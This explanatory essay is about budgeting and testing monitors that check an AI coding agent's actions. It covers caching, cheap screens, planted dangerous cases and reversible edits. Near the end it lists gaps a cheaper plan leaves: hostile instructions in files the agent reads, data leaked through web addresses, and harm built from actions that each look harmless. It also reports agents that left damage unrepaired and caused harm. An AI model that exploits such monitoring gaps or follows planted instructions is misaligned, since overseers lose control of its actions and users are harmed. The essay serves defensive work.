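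Smaller models may save tokens but raise more false alarms. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) rejected some small models for a production system because they blocked too many harmless requests, even though they let through fewer attacks on some tests. AgentRedGuard raised no false alarms on 110 harmless tool results, but its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 2.7%.

The small verifier that Zou and colleagues trained for coding agents suggests that a narrow task can make up for a model's small size. AWS's *AGENTCOST01-BP01 Use the reflection pattern to design efficient agent reasoning loops* recommends using smaller models for verification and running full self-correction only when a quick score is low. It also advises enforcing token limits in software, because an agent can exceed a limit that is stated only in its prompt.

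AWS also recommends turning off self-correction for types of task that never benefit from it. That makes sense for answer quality but is risky for safety, because a check that has never caught anything may still be necessary. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, there is a 61% chance that 500 checks will include no dangerous action.

### Keeping text in the cache and leaving text out

Because a cache matches a prompt from its beginning, a checking prompt should start with the fixed rules, continue with the growing trajectory, and end with the question about the current action. Even a timestamp above the rules could eliminate the whole saving from caching if it changes with each check.

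*Don't Break the Cache* (2026) compared caching strategies on long agent tasks with three providers. Caching everything sometimes increased the delay. Putting changing content at the end of the system prompt and leaving changing tool results out of the cache gave more consistent benefits. A monitor may be able to cache old tool results too, because they don't change within a trajectory.

Caching also affects the choice of model. Artificial Analysis' *Prompt Caching* lists the same cached price, $0.20 per million tokens, for Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, although uncached input costs twice as much on Fable. Rereading a cached trajectory therefore costs the same on either model, and Fable's higher price applies only to new text and output.

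Shortening a checker's input saves time. *PROACT-Agent* (2026) found that a checker with 7 billion parameters was faster than one with 4 billion on typical inputs, but slowed down more as the input grew. Developers should therefore time a checker on trajectories as long as those it will see in use. The worst things to cut from the input are the user's instructions, the proposed action and evidence of the action's effects.

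### Planting known dangerous cases

All of these savings could raise the miss rate, and dangerous actions are too rare in real runs to reveal an increase quickly. *CatchBench* (2026) addresses a similar shortage by planting faults in records of real runs. For example, it changes a record so that a step relies on an outdated version of a file. Because the developer knows where the fault is, they can also tell whether a checker found the right step. The unedited record can be used to test for false alarms.

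A developer can test a live system by inserting a dangerous command where the agent's requests enter the checking system, then discarding the command before it runs, whatever the verdict. This tests whether requests reach the checker as well as whether it judges them correctly. Such a test could have revealed a gap like the one in OpenAI's monitoring of Codex traffic.

If a developer plants 59 cases and the checker catches them all, the developer can be about 95% confident that it misses fewer than 5% of such cases. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, 59 checks that each read 50,000 cached tokens and write 1,000 would cost about $1.18 at Anthropic's prices.

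The planted cases need to vary in difficulty. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes software that tests its checkers with planted false reports. From the start, the checkers caught every obvious one, such as a yield of 999,999%. At first they caught only 33% of the reports that were out of date or otherwise subtly wrong, and 67% of those that mixed real data with false conclusions. After the developers added more checkers, both rates rose to 100%. But each group had only five cases, and catching all five is consistent with a miss rate of up to 45%. Checkers can also become tuned to cases that developers use repeatedly, so developers should keep some new ones in reserve.

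Planted cases measure the miss rate only for the dangers their author thought of. A separate rate for each kind of danger is more useful than an overall average, which depends on how many easy cases the author included.

### A budget for one run

Suppose an agent takes 200 actions: 120 reads, 50 edits that the user can undo, and 30 consequential actions, such as deleting data or sending messages. Each check reads a 50,000-token transcript from the cache at a tenth of the normal price, which costs as much as 5,000 ordinary input tokens. If the checker also reasons, it writes 1,000 output tokens at five times the input price, which adds the cost of another 5,000 input tokens.

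The more expensive plan reasons about every action. The cheaper one sorts actions into tiers, as auto mode does. It screens only the 30 consequential actions, reasons about the three that the screen flags, and reviews the full 100,000-token run once at the end:

| | Calculation | Cost in full-price input tokens |
|---|---|---|
| **Reason about every action** | 200 × 10,000 | **2,000,000** |
| Screen 30 actions | 30 × 5,000 | 150,000 |
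| Reason about three of them | 3 × 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Review the whole run once | 100,000 + 2,000 × 5 | 110,000 |
| **Cheaper plan in total** | | **290,000** |

The screen's one-word verdicts would add only 150 tokens in total. Sonnet 5.5's prices match these assumptions, so the plans cost about $4.00 and $0.58 per run.

Nearly all of the saving comes from not checking the 170 reads and edits. Replacing the screen with reasoning about all 30 consequential actions would raise the cheaper plan's cost only from 58 to 82 cents. Suppose one consequential action in 1,000 is dangerous and the screen misses 6.6% of dangerous actions, as auto mode's fast filter did on real cases. If the reasoning caught everything the screen missed, the extra 24 cents would be worth paying when a missed action does more than about $120 of harm on average.

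Checking fewer actions also reduces false alarms. If a check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions and each false alarm costs $5 of a person's time, checking all 200 actions adds about $4.00 per run, as much as the tokens cost. Checking only 30 of them adds about $0.60.

The budget assumes that the transcript is always in the cache, which is less likely when checks are far apart. If ten of the 30 screens came after Anthropic's five-minute cache had expired, caching the transcript again would add about 575,000 tokens and triple the cost of the cheaper plan. A one-hour cache would prevent most of this extra cost, but adding new text to it costs twice the input price.

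The cheaper plan could miss several kinds of harm, or catch them too late:

- A file or web page that the agent reads may contain hostile instructions. The plan can stop the agent from following them only if that leads to a consequential action.
- A web request that looks like a read can send private data in its address, so it belongs with the consequential actions.
- An edit to a configuration file can change a live system at once, as Ji and colleagues' test suggests. An edit can also add harmful code that runs during the next routine test.
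- The screen may pass a dangerous action, such as deleting a colleague's files. The final review may notice, but it can't bring the files back.
- A series of harmless-looking actions can cause harm together, and the final review may be the first check to connect them.

### When edits can't be undone

If the 50 edits are permanent, a review at the end no longer protects them, so the plan has to screen 80 actions before they run. If the screen still flags one in ten, screening uses 400,000 tokens, reasoning uses 80,000 and the final review uses 110,000, for a total of 590,000. That is about twice as many tokens as the original plan uses, but less than a third of what reasoning about everything would use.

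The extra 300,000 tokens cost 60 cents per run on Sonnet 5.5. If one edit in 10,000 is dangerous and the checks catch 83% of those, screening the edits saves money when the average dangerous edit does more than about $145 of harm.

Making edits reversible often uses fewer tokens than checking each one. In Caper, saving a copy of the workspace took about a third of a second and used no tokens, so doing this before each of the 50 edits would add about 17 seconds. If a live system uses a file as soon as it changes, restoring the old version may come too late. In that case, the agent can edit a separate copy that goes live only after the final review.

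A model other than the agent should do that review. Wu and colleagues also tested YoloFS, which holds changes in a separate copy but relies on the agent to notice and undo any damage. On the tasks with hidden harm, the agent undid nothing in 36 of the 102 dangerous runs, and 33 of those 36 ended in harm.

If the edits can't be undone or held back, and one bad edit could be ruinous, the developer can drop the screen and reason about all 80 actions before they run. With the final review, that uses 910,000 tokens, still less than half the tokens needed to reason about all 200 actions.
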